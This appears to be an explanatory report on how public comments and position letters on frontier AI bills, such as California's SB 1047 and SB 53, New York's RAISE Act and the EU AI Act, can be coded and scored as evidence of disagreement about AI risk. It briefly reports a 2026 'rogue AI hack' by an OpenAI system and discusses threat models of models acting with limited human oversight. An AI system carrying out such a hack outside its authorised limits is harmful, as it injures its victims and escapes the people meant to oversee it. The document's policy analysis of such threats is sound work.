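# Public comments on frontier AI bills as evidence of disagreement about risk

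## What do people submit on a frontier AI bill, and where is it kept?

A frontier model is one of the most capable AI models of its time. Since 2024, California, New York and the European Union have adopted laws for these models. Most of the laws apply to models above a compute threshold, which is an amount of training computation measured in floating-point operations (FLOP). While lawmakers and officials were drafting the laws, companies, trade associations, academics, AI safety groups, civil rights groups, unions and public bodies wrote to them. A submission is a letter, written comment, testimony or position paper addressed to a body that is making a law or rule. A stakeholder group is a class of submitters with a common position in the matter.

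Lobbyists and legislative staff are the usual readers of submissions, but submissions are also among the few documents in which people with a stake in AI make signed, dated statements about how dangerous the technology is, what it will soon be able to do and what regulating it would cost. Anyone who can get a letter from 2024 can compare it with what had happened by 2026. The value of the comparison depends on which submissions survive and who can read them, which varies a good deal between legislatures.

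### How a California bill gathers its record

A California bill passes through several committees in each chamber, and each committee collects its own position letters, mostly through an online portal. The Senate Privacy, Digital Technologies, and Consumer Protection Committee's *Committee Policy on Letters of Support and Opposition* (2026) requires letters for a Monday hearing to arrive by noon on the previous Monday. Its staff may ignore a letter sent only to another committee, because the writer may have changed position since. A coalition letter, which the committee also calls a "NASCAR" letter, presumably for its rows of logos, must name a person for every organisation that signs.

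Besides "support" and "oppose", a letter can take two conditional positions. "Support if amended" means that the writer would back the bill with certain changes but does not back it yet, and "oppose unless amended" means that the writer opposes the bill but would stop if it were changed. Committees differ in how they list these positions. In its June 2024 analysis of SB 1047, the first big California bill on frontier models, the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection (2024) gave each its own heading. It listed the Electronic Frontier Foundation and Oakland Privacy under "support if amended", and the software trade group BSA and California Life Sciences under "oppose unless amended". Under the Senate privacy committee's 2026 rules, BSA and California Life Sciences would have appeared as plain opponents, and the other two would have been left off the list, though their letters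 would have stayed on file. Another committee's rules, on the California Senate's *Letters of Support and Opposition* page, exclude both conditional positions from the list. The Senate Appropriations Committee (2026) lists no positions at all. A tally of supporters and opponents taken from printed lists therefore depends partly on each committee's rules.

The hearing itself leaves little time for argument. CalMatters' transcript *Senate Standing Committee on Judiciary* (2024) covers the session of 2 April 2024, when SB 1047 was on the committee's calendar. The chair, Senator Thomas Umberg, allowed two main witnesses a side and two minutes per witness, a total of eight minutes of prepared argument on a bill before members' questions. Everyone else could come to the microphone and give a name, an affiliation and a position, which Umberg called "me too" testimony. Anyone with more to say could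 send a letter.

CalMatters' *Assembly Standing Committee on Judiciary* (2024) shows that the Assembly's judiciary committee followed much the same rules that July. At its hearing on a bill about the inspector general of BART, the Bay Area's rail system, BART's representative gave a "support if amended" position in one sentence, and three unions withdrew their opposition because of new amendments. A researcher who relied on the list printed before that hearing would have recorded the wrong position for all three unions.

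The printed list is part of the committee analysis, which staff write before the hearing. The analysis also contains a summary of the bill, some background and a selection of arguments from the letters. For SB 1047 in June 2024, staff named 39 supporters and 19 opponents, besides the four organisations with conditional positions. They quoted from five letters, three for the bill and two against. Most of the other organisations appear only as names. One of the two opposing letters came from the California Chamber of Commerce on behalf of a coalition of trade associations, and the list does not show how many of the 19 opponents had simply signed that letter. The opponents include the Flasher Barricade Association, a trade group for roadwork traffic control, but the list does not show what it thinks about AI risk. None of the leading frontier developers is listed under its own name, though several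 belonged to trade associations that are.

The analyses also include the opinions of the staff who write them. The staff who wrote this one told members that "SB 1047's requirements are not onerous", which the Chamber disputed. Jerry Hill, a former Democratic state senator, complained to the news organisation CalMatters (2026) that some committee consultants put slanted positions into their analyses. An analysis is good evidence that an organisation took a side on a given date, but finding out why requires reading the organisation's letter.

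### What the public can read

California's position letters are public records, but the public cannot open the portal that holds them. Legislative staff provide letters on request, one bill at a time. Lawmakers consider more than 2,000 bills a year, some with dozens of letters each. CalMatters asked for direct access to the portal, and the Legislature refused.

The outlet then began to request letters in bulk. In May 2026 the Assembly handed over the letters it had received between 1 January and 10 February. By then, many of the bills had died, changed heavily or moved to the other chamber (CalMatters, 2026). Assembly Bills 2063 and 2557 would have put all letters online, but neither got a hearing. At least ten other state legislatures, including Hawaii's and West Virginia's, already post theirs. The delay matters most to people who want to influence a vote. Selection is a larger problem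 for a study of letters from 2024, because the easiest letters to find are those that their writers chose to publish or that somebody thought worth requesting.

Some of the most informative letters never went to a committee. In August 2024, OpenAI wrote to SB 1047's author, Senator Scott Wiener, and Anthropic wrote to Governor Gavin Newsom. Both letters became public, but a search of only committee files could miss them. In New York, letters to the governor go into a "bill jacket", a file that the public can read after the governor has acted.

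Private lobbying leaves much less of a public record. Steve Glazer, another former Democratic senator, told CalMatters that "there's a lot of influencing that happens in the shadows". Organisations that employ lobbyists in California file quarterly reports of the bills they worked on and the money they spent. Federal lobbying reports are similar, and neither kind has to include the arguments. The European Commission publishes lists of the meetings that commissioners and senior officials hold with lobbyists, usually with little more than a subject line. Winshell (2025), in *California's AI Safety Law Beats New York's to Finish Line*, reported that tech industry lobbying weakened SB 53, the California law that followed SB 1047. Anyone can compare the drafts to see what changed, but there is mostly no record of who asked for each change or what danger or cost they cited. If a company's letters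 never mention a danger, that is weak evidence that its staff did not discuss it with lawmakers.

### Requests and rules in Washington, questionnaires in Brussels

US federal agencies collect written comments in two main ways. In a request for information, officials put questions to the public before proposing anything. Anyone may answer, and the officials don't have to reply. In notice-and-comment rulemaking, under the Administrative Procedure Act of 1946, the agency publishes a proposed rule and takes written comments. It must then explain its final rule and respond to the significant comments, roughly those that would give a reason to change the rule if they were right. If the agency ignores one, a court can strike the rule down.

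A comment on a proposed rule may become an exhibit in a lawsuit, so commenters have reason to be specific and attach data. The agency's answer adds a second dated statement on the same point. A reply to a request for information takes little effort and can cover any topic. In September 2024, the Commerce Department proposed a rule for frontier models that would have required developers above a compute threshold to report on their training runs and safety tests. President Trump revoked the executive order behind the proposal in January 2025, before the department had issued a final rule.

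The European Commission usually consults the public through an online questionnaire. Respondents tick answers, fill in some text boxes and may attach a position paper. The Commission publishes the contributions and writes a summary, though individuals can ask to stay anonymous. It consulted this way in 2020 on its white paper on AI, the forerunner of the EU's AI Act. Ticked boxes are easy to count, but officials chose the options, so a respondent may have ticked a danger it would never have raised itself. The attached papers are more like California position letters. The later negotiations among the Parliament, the member states and the Commission have no equally complete file.

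### The bills and laws, 2024 to 2026

Letters sent in April and August about SB 1047, the Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act, concern rather different bills, because the text changed a good deal in the Legislature. The March 2024 version, as the Senate Judiciary Committee (2024) described it, required developers to determine before training whether they could rule out a "hazardous capability", and to certify the answer under penalty of perjury. Only developers who could not rule it out had to adopt a series of safeguards. In June the Assembly privacy committee removed a later version of this exemption, so that every covered developer would have to write safety plans and assess risks. The committee also made outside audits compulsory from 2028. By late August the start date for audits had moved to 2026, and the standard in the safety plan had changed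 from "reasonable assurance" to "reasonable care".

The final text is in the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024). It covered models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations at a cost above $100 million, plus some expensive modified versions of them. In June, Assembly staff had put that at roughly ten times the computation behind any existing model. Before training, a developer had to secure the model against theft and misuse, build in the ability to shut it down, and adopt a safety and security protocol, a written plan for testing the model for dangerous abilities and for limiting the danger. Afterwards the developer could not release the model, or use it for much beyond testing, if there was an unreasonable risk that it would cause or materially enable a critical harm. The bill's authors defined critical harm as any of the following:

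- mass casualties from the making or use of a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon;
- mass casualties, or at least $500 million of damage, from cyberattacks on critical infrastructure that a model conducts or gives precise instructions for;
- mass casualties, or at least $500 million of damage, from a model that acts with limited human oversight and does something that would be a crime of intent, recklessness or gross negligence if a person did it, with death, great bodily injury or loss of property as the result;
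- other grave harms to public safety and security of comparable severity.

The definition excluded harms from information that an ordinary person could reasonably find elsewhere. It also excluded harms from a model combined with other software if the model did not materially contribute to that software's ability to cause them. The drafters gave a figure for damage but not for deaths.

Both chambers passed SB 1047 at the end of August 2024, and Newsom vetoed it on 29 September. In the *SB 1047 Veto Message* (2024), he agreed that California could not wait for a catastrophe, but objected that singling out models by size and cost could give the public "a false sense of security". He wanted more attention to where and how a system is used.

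After the veto, Newsom convened a working group of experts, which reported in June 2025. Wiener rewrote SB 53 around its recommendations. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection (2025) called the new bill a "light-touch approach". Developers would publish how they assess and manage catastrophic risks, and the state would prescribe no particular standard. The Chamber of Commerce and its coalition, outright opponents in 2024, now opposed the bill unless amended. That July the committee still wanted yearly audits from 2030, but the final bill did not include them. According to a further analysis by the committee, late amendments limited the main duties to developers with revenue above $500 million and narrowed some kinds of reportable incident to those that actually cause harm. The text in ETO AGORA's database of AI laws, *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), also lowered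 the threshold for catastrophic risk from more than 100 deaths or serious injuries to more than 50. Newsom signed SB 53 exactly a year after his veto.

SB 53 has been in force since 1 January 2026, and people are already arguing about its scope again. *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks* (Pho, 2026) reports that the law did not cover a hack by an OpenAI system, which Wiener regards as a mistake. On 18 September 2026 Newsom ordered state agencies to develop recommendations on measures including compulsory independent verification and kill switches (Moses, *California State Politics AI Safety Overview*, 2026). By early December the state's attorney general and a state senator had introduced a bill with "speed limits" for AI development, according to CBS News' *California AG, state senator, introduce bill to strengthen AI guardrails* (2026). The bill will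 bring a new round of letters. In *Trust but Verify*, Ziosi (2026) expects how California carries out SB 53 to matter in the rest of the United States and abroad.

New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act was originally closer to SB 1047. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in December 2025 on condition that lawmakers amend it, and she signed the amended version on 27 March 2026. The amendment, in the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*, replaced the original article with a new one. According to the law firm Cooley's *New York's Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026), it removed the yearly audit, the ban on deploying a model with an unreasonable risk of critical harm, and the section protecting whistleblowers, and it cut the maximum fines by 90%. Most of what replaced these provisions came from SB 53, but New York kept a shorter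 deadline for incident reports and added a duty to register with the state and pay a fee. Submissions on RAISE from 2025 therefore concern a text that has since been replaced. The new version takes effect on 1 January 2027. By mid-November 2026, registration was open and the state's attorney general had announced an enforcement unit, according to EconoTimes' *New York Attorney General Creates AI Unit to Enforce RAISE Act* (2026). Illinois has since enacted a similar law, according to AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026).

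The EU's AI Act entered into force on 1 August 2024 and covers far more than frontier models. Its duties for general-purpose models, which can do many different tasks, began to apply a year later. Every provider of such a model must document it, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data, with some exemptions for open-source models. Providers of models with "systemic risk", which the Act presumes when training uses more than 10²⁵ FLOP, must also test them, reduce the risks, secure the models and report serious incidents. A code of practice published in July 2025 explains how providers can meet these duties, with chapters on transparency, copyright, and safety and security. Signing is voluntary, but providers that do not sign must show compliance another way. The Commission has been able to enforce the duties with fines since 2 August 2026, though providers have until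 August 2027 to comply for models that were on the market before August 2025.

| | SB 1047, as passed | SB 53, as signed | RAISE Act, as amended | EU AI Act, systemic-risk models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Compute threshold | over 10²⁶ operations | over 10²⁶ | over 10²⁶ | over 10²⁵ (presumption) |
| Money threshold | training cost over $100 million | revenue over $500 million for the heavier duties | revenue over $500 million for the heavier duties | none |
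| Size of harm | mass casualties or $500 million | over 50 dead or seriously injured, or over $1 billion | same as SB 53 | no figure |
| Outside audit | yearly from 2026 | none | none | none in the Act; the code calls for outside evaluators, with exceptions |
| Deadline for reporting incidents | 72 hours | 15 days; 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | 72 hours; 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | "without undue delay" |
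| Status in December 2026 | never law | in force | takes effect 1 January 2027 | in force and enforceable |

The 2025 White House request differs from the others because there was no bill. The Office of Science and Technology Policy asked what should go into a national AI Action Plan, closed the request on 15 March 2025 and then published all the comments. The White House counted more than 10,000. That is a much fuller public record than California's. The request placed no duty on any developer. The plan, released in July 2025, lists actions for federal agencies, and turning any of it into law would take further steps.

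### Threat models, capability forecasts and cost claims

Three kinds of statement in these documents bear on disagreement about risk. One is a threat model, an account of who or what would cause a harm with AI, by which steps, and how large the harm would be. In SB 1047's clause on cyberattacks, for example, an attacker follows a model's precise instructions, disables critical infrastructure and does at least $500 million of damage. Many letters are less specific. The Center for AI Safety Action Fund, a co-sponsor of the bill, wrote that without a law "the safety of its citizens could be imperiled", but the passage reprinted by the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection does not explain how.

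A capability forecast is a statement that AI will or will not be able to do a given thing by a given time. Newsom came close to making one when he wrote that smaller, specialised models "may emerge as equally or even more dangerous" than the large ones. But he gave no date, and a claim that something "may" happen is hard to prove wrong.

A cost claim is a statement of what a law would cost those it covers or the wider economy. The California Chamber of Commerce wrote that SB 1047 would create "significant regulatory uncertainty and therefore high compliance costs", but gave no figure. This was also a conditional prediction, because it applies only if the bill becomes law. In the same short passage, the Chamber warned of criminal liability, complained that the bill regulated the technology instead of its risky uses, and predicted less innovation in California. Classifying the whole letter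 as a cost claim would therefore leave out most of its content.

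## How is a letter turned into claims that can be counted and scored?

Coding means sorting passages of text into defined categories in order to count and compare them. The coder first decides which submissions to include and removes duplicates. The coder then splits each text into individual claims, labels every claim, and checks whether a second person would choose the same labels. Comparing the claims with later events is a separate and harder task, partly because SB 1047 never became law.

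### Choosing the documents and removing copies

The set needs a selection rule that someone else could apply to get the same documents. For US federal comments on AI, Tran, Gueorguieva and colleagues (2026), in *Honest Brokers in AI Regulation*, searched the Federal Register, the government's daily journal of rules and notices, for eight terms such as "frontier model". Each proposed rule or request for information has a file called a docket, and they kept 40 dockets that were closely related to AI and had led to some government response. These held 13,698 comments, and the team's final set had 2,664.

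Most of the loss came from the team's decision to drop comments under two pages, which removed 10,452 comments, about 80% of them from individuals. That rule is sensible for counting citations, because short comments seldom contain any, but in a study of how worried people are about AI, it would exclude most of the individuals who commented.

Coders also have to deal with copies, because campaign groups often give their supporters a template to send in, and a count of every copy reflects the size of the group's mailing list. Tran and colleagues removed exact copies and any comment whose text was more than 90% similar to another in the same docket, based on how many characters must be inserted or deleted to turn one text into the other. To see whether 90% was a reasonable limit, they read all 47 pairs of near-copies. In one pair, an animation artist and a small business owner had sent almost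 the same paragraphs about AI companies and copyright, changing little besides their occupations. Removing either comment loses no arguments, but it does lose information about which occupations feel threatened.

Comparing every pair of comments becomes impractical when there are millions. *DOCKET* (Spangher, Peale and colleagues, 2026) collected 42.3 million comments on US federal rules, many of them from the 2017 fight over net neutrality. It grouped similar comments into clusters using MinHash, which reduces each text to a short numerical fingerprint so that texts that share many phrases tend to get similar fingerprints. It then extracted claims from one representative comment in each cluster.

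California's equivalent of the form letter is the coalition letter. The simplest way to handle one is to code its text once and record the signatories separately. The California Chamber of Commerce's coalition letter on SB 1047 then counts as one set of claims, no matter how many trade associations signed it.

### Splitting and labelling

A workable rule for dividing a letter into claims is to read each paragraph for context and start a new claim wherever one part of a passage could be true while the rest is false. *Stakeholder Suite* (Chenene, Rouhier and colleagues, 2025), which describes software for mapping public debates about energy projects, uses whole paragraphs because a sentence is often too short to carry its full meaning. Paragraphs are too big for lobbying letters, where one can contain a description of the bill, a prediction and an accusation. Spangher and colleagues use a smaller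 unit, the claim, which they define as a specific statement about an existing or hypothetical provision. That definition is too narrow for a study of disagreement about risk, because it excludes statements like "AI could help someone make a bioweapon", which isn't about any provision.

Each claim then gets four labels:

- the submitter's stakeholder group;
- the type of claim, such as a threat model, a capability forecast, a cost claim or a description of the bill;
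- the direction, meaning whether the claim counts for or against the bill;
- the stated evidence, if the writer gives any.

Each claim has its own direction, which can differ from the letter's overall position because opponents sometimes praise part of a bill. The evidence label records only whether the writer offers something a reader could look up, not whether that source supports the claim.

### Would a second coder agree?

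Coders write their definitions in a codebook, and two people then apply it separately to the same passages. The share of passages on which they agree is easy to understand but overstates how reliable their coding is, since two people who assigned labels at random would also agree quite often. Cohen's kappa corrects for this chance agreement.

Suppose two coders decide whether each of 100 claims describes a threat model. Both answer yes for 20 claims and no for 65. The first coder alone answers yes for 5, and the second alone for 10, so they agree on 85 claims. Overall the first coder said yes to 25% of the claims and the second to 30%. If they had handed out labels at random in those proportions, both would have said yes to 0.25 × 0.30 = 7.5% of the claims and no to 0.75 × 0.70 = 52.5%. Chance alone would give 60% agreement. Kappa is the part of the remaining 40% that the coders achieved:

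κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement) = (0.85 − 0.60) / (1 − 0.60) = 0.625

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance. *Assessing the Reliability of Large Language Models for Deductive Qualitative Coding* (2025) follows a common convention in which 0.61 to 0.80 is "substantial" agreement and anything higher is "almost perfect".

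Kappa can be low when a category is rare, even if coders agree on most claims. Suppose the coders again agree on 85 claims, but both say yes to only 2 and no to 83, with the same 5 and 10 disagreements. Chance agreement rises to about 83%, and kappa falls to 0.13. Something similar happened in *The As-If Machine* (2026), an experiment on how people think about distant policy risks. In a random sample of 100 responses, each coder found only 9 to 13 positive cases. Agreement was 93% to 96%, but kappa was 0.66 to 0.80, with wide margins of error. Many of the interesting threat models are rare in letters, so a low kappa may not mean bad coding. *The Law of Stop* (2026) recommends reading kappa together with the plain agreement rate.

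Verdicts are harder to agree on than topics. In *Mapping the Authorized Boundary* (2026), two people used a scale of five verdicts to judge how Australian universities' rules applied to uses of generative AI. They agreed in 43 of 75 cases, with a kappa of 0.395. Of the 32 disagreements, 21 were either between "potential policy breach" and "clearly prohibited" or between "indeterminate" and "permitted with conditions". Scoring predictions with a handful of verdicts is likely to produce similar disagreements over borderline cases. If one group's claims do better than another's by two or three verdicts, a second coder could easily reverse the order.

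### What language models do, and who checks them

Researchers now use large language models for much of the reading. Spangher and colleagues used one to extract 13.6 million claims. Human annotators checked 50 labels from each of the eleven steps and found 95% of them correct.

A model's accuracy depends a lot on the question. In *When Models Disagree*, Najera, Moon and colleagues (2026) gave four models 1,260 comments on a federal rule about which foods shops must stock if they accept food stamps. The models matched human labels 91% to 96% of the time on whether a comment supported or opposed the rule. They matched only 41% to 70% of the time on its main argument, even with a list of 17 arguments drawn up by experts, and all four models agreed with each other on just 30% of the comments. Often several answers were reasonable. For example, a convenience store worker complained about both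 the burden on small stores and wasted inventory. When the models could use their own words, one labelled the objection as the burden and another as the waste. A model can therefore count supporters and opponents of an AI bill fairly well, but a person needs to read the passages to count the dangers that commenters fear.

Some teams use a second model to check the first. In the system that Chenene and colleagues built, the checker caught 75% of the arguments that had no support in the source, but it also rejected 55% of the sound ones. That may suit a company that wants to avoid embarrassing mistakes, but it is bad for counting arguments. When the system sorted stakeholders' arguments by position, it scored 0.94 out of 1 on arguments against a project but 0.63 on arguments for it, on a measure that combines misses and false alarms. If a similar system read letters on SB 1047, it could represent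 opponents' arguments much more accurately than supporters' arguments.

A safeguard that takes less work is to make the model quote the source of each claim. In *Traceable by Design*, Bertaglia, Gui and colleagues (2026) analysed 4,322 responses to the European Commission's consultation on a planned consumer law, the Digital Fairness Act. The model had to copy at least one supporting passage word for word for every topic it assigned. Software then searched the source paragraphs for the 20,951 quotations and found 99.1% of them. The team also built a website where anyone can go from a number in a table to the quotations behind it, and then to the original submissions.

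Such a link lets a reader who doubts a label check it against the passage in seconds, and it also exposes invented quotations. But a genuine quotation can still have the wrong label, and Bertaglia and colleagues leave a systematic test of the labels to future work. A link also doesn't help with claims that the model never saw. Their software skipped paragraphs that looked like noise, and they warn that it could wrongly skip tables and itemised recommendations, where a trade association may put its main demands. They kept a record of the skipped paragraphs so that others can check them.

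### The Chamber of Progress letter

On 11 March 2024 the tech industry association Chamber of Progress (2024) wrote to the Senate Judiciary Committee to oppose SB 1047. Todd O'Boyle, its senior director of technology policy, signed the letter. The letter is short and contains most of the types of claim a coder encounters. The table lists ten of its main claims.

| Claim | Type | Direction | Evidence given |
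|---|---|---|---|
| The bill "regulates frontier model developers" instead of problematic users | description of the bill | against | none |
| Developers must guard against "every conceivable harm" | description of the bill | against | quotes one clause |
| "All of this" must happen before training | description of the bill | against | none |
| Models "spun out of control" and similar threats have "no basis in reality" | threat model, denied | against | none |
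| One provision "stands to bring covered model development to a halt" | conditional prediction | against | none |
| Halting development seems to be the provision's "transparent aim" | motive | against | none |
| The largest existing models, and models built on them, get "special treatment" | description of the bill | against | none |
| The bill will "inevitably" lead to fewer new models from upstarts | conditional prediction | against | none |
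| Generative AI "stands to catalyze medical advancements" for conditions like Alzheimer's | capability forecast | against | none |
| CalCompute, a public computing cluster in the bill, "would advance innovation" | conditional prediction | for | none |

O'Boyle cited three sources (a newspaper article, a state report and a news story), all in one paragraph about the benefits of AI and the size of California's AI industry. He gave no source for his claims about what the bill would do to developers. He was optimistic about what AI would achieve in medicine and education but dismissed the idea that it might become dangerous, so a single label for "believes AI will be powerful" would fit him badly.

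In their account of stakeholder positions, the Senate Judiciary Committee's staff quoted three paragraphs of the letter, all about competition. A coder who relied on that account would have classed the association as worried about startups and missed its view of the danger.

### Which claims can events settle?

A claim can get one of five outcome marks, which describe the position in December 2026:

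- **Borne out:** the event or the text matches the claim in its main respects, including any size or date.
- **Partly borne out:** an important part of the claim matches and another important part does not.
- **Not borne out:** the text contradicts the claim, the date has passed without the event, or the opposite has happened.
- **Not yet due:** the claim has a date, or a condition that may still come about, and events have not settled it.
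- **Untestable:** the wording is too vague, or the condition can no longer come about.

Claims about what a bill contains are the easiest to score, because anyone with the right version can check them the same day. LegiScan's *Bill Texts* (2024) lists twelve versions of SB 1047. O'Boyle wrote between the first version (7 February) and the second (20 March), so the fair comparison is with the bill as Wiener introduced it, the State of California's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Systems Act* (2024).

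O'Boyle correctly states that the bill regulated developers and not users. Its duties fell on developers and on operators of large computing clusters. The phrase "every conceivable harm" is inaccurate, because the bill already had a short list of severe harms, much like the one in the final version. The last item on the list, threats of comparable severity, is open-ended but still limited to severe threats.

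The claim about timing is partly correct. The bill used the term "positive safety determination" for a developer's finding that a model would not have a hazardous capability. A developer that could not make this finding before training could still adopt safeguards, train the model, test it and make the determination afterwards, unless an unreasonable risk of critical harm remained. The claim about special treatment is also partly correct. The bill exempted models built on other models from its main duties, but this applied regardless of who built them, and the bill had no exemption for large companies.

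These marks hold only for March 2024. An amended April text, in *SB1047 California Artificial Intelligence* (2024), replaced the positive safety determination with a "limited duty exemption" and no longer required developers to decide whether they qualified. Early versions also carried the threat of perjury charges, but by August the bill contained no criminal violations, according to *SB 1047 Media Advisory* (2024) from the Future of Life Institute, which supported the bill. A warning about criminal liability that was correct in March could therefore be wrong by August.

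Claims that a bill lacks something take more work to check because they require reading the whole text, whereas a single line can show that a safeguard is present. *AI-Voyager* (2026) describes a system for questioning AI bills in which automated reviewers reject any claim of absence that rests on an excerpt.

A capability forecast is testable if it names an ability and a date, such as "By the end of 2026, an AI system will break into a company's network without human help." O'Boyle's forecasts about education and Alzheimer's have no date, so nobody can say when they have failed. Supporters were vague too. The Senate Judiciary Committee reprinted a passage in which Encode Justice, a co-sponsor of the bill, wrote that models above the compute threshold were expected to "emerge soon". A coder has to decide what "soon" means before looking up what happened.

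An undated claim, such as O'Boyle's "no basis in reality", is untestable unless an event has already settled it. In 2026 an OpenAI system carried out a hack that Pho's article counts among the first "rogue AI hacks". One such case gives the idea of a model out of control some basis in reality, so the claim is not borne out. Another coder might object that O'Boyle meant disasters on the scale of the bill's critical harms, and mark the claim untestable. The coders of the university rules split on borderline cases like this one.

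No incident or statistic could refute O'Boyle's remark about the bill's "transparent aim" or a supporter's statement that safety should come before profit. Claims like these belong in the count of what people wrote, but they get no score for accuracy.

### Predictions about a law that never took effect

O'Boyle's predictions of a halt, fewer upstarts and benefits from CalCompute all depended on SB 1047 becoming law, so they can't be tested now that Newsom has vetoed it. The continued growth of AI since 2024 isn't evidence against him, because the law he was worried about never took effect. Supporters' claims that the bill would have prevented disasters can't be tested for the same reason.

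The veto did make it possible to test predictions about what would happen without the bill. Supporters made some of these, though not all were specific enough to score. For example, the Center for AI Safety Action Fund warned that Californians' safety could be at risk without a law, which is too vague to score. The opponents' main predictions couldn't be tested because they depended on the bill becoming law. A low score for supporters could partly reflect that difference.

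Two sides can seem to contradict each other when only one has made a testable claim. Wiener answered concerns about innovation by telling the Senate Judiciary Committee that the vast majority of AI startups would have "zero new duties". That claim is about the bill's coverage, so a reader can check it against the text and the size of startups' models. O'Boyle made a prediction about the market. Both could have been right if, for example, investors had avoided small developers for fear that they would eventually grow large enough to be covered.

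SB 53 is in force and has the same compute threshold as SB 1047, so it is a reasonable test of the claim that any state law on frontier models would drive developers out of California. But it lacks SB 1047's rules on shutdown, audits and the release of dangerous models, so it can't show whether those rules would have been workable.

If developers had left California because of SB 53, that would have supported SB 1047's opponents, since a stricter law would presumably have driven out at least as many. Developers staying is weaker evidence against those opponents, because they may be staying because SB 53 is mild. There is also no California without SB 53 to compare with, and less than a year has passed.

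### The trouble with "potentially"

The Brier score measures the accuracy of forecasts given as probabilities. It is the square of the difference between the stated probability and the outcome, where the outcome is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Zero is a perfect score and 1 is the worst possible. A forecast of 50% always scores 0.25. Over many forecasts, people get better average scores if they are confident when they are right and cautious when they might be wrong.

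Letter writers seldom give probabilities. They write "may", "could" or "potentially", so a letter's score depends almost entirely on how the coder reads those words. Suppose a writer warns that a model will potentially help someone carry out a large cyberattack, and the attack happens. If the coder reads "potentially" as 30%, the writer gets a Brier score of (0.3 − 1)² = 0.49, which is worse than the 0.25 for guessing 50%. If the coder reads it as 70%, the score is (0.7 − 1)² = 0.09, which is good. If the attack doesn't happen, the two scores are swapped.

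The February text of SB 1047 included a finding that AI without proper human control "may also have the potential to be used to create novel threats". Because it uses both "may" and "potential", the finding is consistent with almost any probability. O'Boyle's "stands to" is hardly clearer, though "inevitably" must mean close to 100%.

The five outcome marks avoid made-up probabilities, but they still favor hedged claims, which can be marked right but almost never wrong. A fair tally therefore counts hedged and unhedged predictions separately for both sides.

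### Which claims get a score

In the large comment projects of 2026, Spangher and colleagues connect claims to the provisions they address and to the agencies' replies, and Tran and colleagues study the sources that commenters cite. Neither team checks whether predictions came true.

Later sections give outcome marks to a hand-picked set of claims from submissions that the public can read, in full or in quotation. Most of the claims mention a clause, a number or an event that a reader can check. No second coder has marked them, so there is no kappa.

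Choosing claims this way favours letters that their writers chose to publish, and the striking sentences that reporters and committee staff like to quote. Writers who make specific claims risk being publicly wrong, a risk that vague writers mostly avoid. Hindsight can also bias the choice, because a claim looks more worth scoring once a relevant event has happened. A stricter study would draw its claims at random from a complete set of letters, before anyone looked up the outcomes.

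The date of the count also affects the scores. Suppose one writer forecast in 2024 that AI would do a certain thing by 2030, and another forecast that it wouldn't. If AI does it in 2026, the first writer is right and the second is wrong. If AI hasn't done it by December 2026, neither forecast can be scored yet. Before the deadline, only the writer who expected the advance can be proved right, so a count made in 2026 favours people who expected fast progress.

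## Who submits comments on AI rules, and what evidence do they bring?

Most people who comment on AI policy in the United States write as private individuals, but researchers know more about the evidence that organisations submit. The largest case is the White House's 2025 request for ideas for its AI Action Plan. NITRD, the federal programme that coordinates computing research, published 10,068 responses, and the Institute for Progress (IFP), a think tank, turned them into a searchable database. According to IFP's *What Does America Think the Trump Administration Should Do About AI?* (2025), 9,313 of the responses, about 93%, came from individuals. About 40% of these people gave no name or used an obvious pseudonym. About 95% wrote about AI and copyright, many of them about the effect on artists. IFP judged over 90% of the individual comments to be very short, negative and without substance.

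IFP based the rest of its analysis on 721 submissions from organisations. It used AI to extract 4,784 recommendations from them, including 1,129 on infrastructure, 605 on gathering evidence of AI's risks and 194 on export controls. Frontier developers concentrated on infrastructure, deregulation and global engagement, and tended to avoid ethics, civil rights and evidence of risks. The counts are a rough guide to what organisations cared about, since an idea that an organisation split into five requests could be counted five times.

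In *Whose Voice Counts?*, Karakanta, Christiansen and colleagues (2026) analysed the same letters with topic modelling, which uses software to look for groups of words that tend to occur together. Individuals wrote mostly about AI's impact on life, and other groups wrote more about its development. This fits IFP's finding, because an artist who complains about copyright is usually also worried about making a living. Karakanta and colleagues also compared the letters with the finished plan and concluded that the plan mainly reflects the private sector's concerns.

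The plan left out requests from organisations as well as individuals. IAPP's *AI in every home*, an analysis by an association of privacy professionals, covers 755 comments from organisations. Many of them asked for guidance on copyright, a national privacy law or guardrails on high-risk uses of AI, and the plan contained none of the three. It did take up their requests for AI education, data centres and cooperation between government and industry. These matches are weak evidence that the comments influenced the plan, because President Trump had made American AI dominance its aim before anyone commented, and companies may have asked for things they expected the administration to want anyway.

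### When a trade association counts as civil society

Carvão, Yashiro and Jeloka (2025), in *The People Have Spoken*, sorted all 10,068 responses by type of institution and by worldview. They used six worldviews from earlier work:

- accelerationists want speed and few rules;
- responsible AI advocates want fairness, transparency and accountability;
- open AI innovators want open-source models and shared data;
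- safety advocates worry about long-term and catastrophic risks;
- supporters of public interest AI put rights, inclusion and public welfare first;
- national security hawks treat AI as a strategic asset in competition with other countries.

The language model Gemini 1.5 Flash gave each comment up to two of these labels and put the commenter into one of three groups. It also discarded 485 comments as unserious, off-topic or too vague. After some corrections by hand, the team had 16 comments from "Big Tech", 249 from "Small Tech" and 9,318 from "civil society".

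The last group is so large because of how the categories are defined. Civil society includes all individuals, charities, universities, media outlets and governments, as well as trade associations in any industry and big companies outside the technology sector, such as JPMorgan Chase and PepsiCo. If IFP's count of individuals is right, only 755 responses came from organisations, and at least 265 of those belong to the two technology groups. That leaves at most 490 organisations among the 9,318 responses in civil society, so about 95% of the group consists of individuals, most of whom wrote about copyright. The remaining few hundred include the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, and the US Chamber of Commerce.

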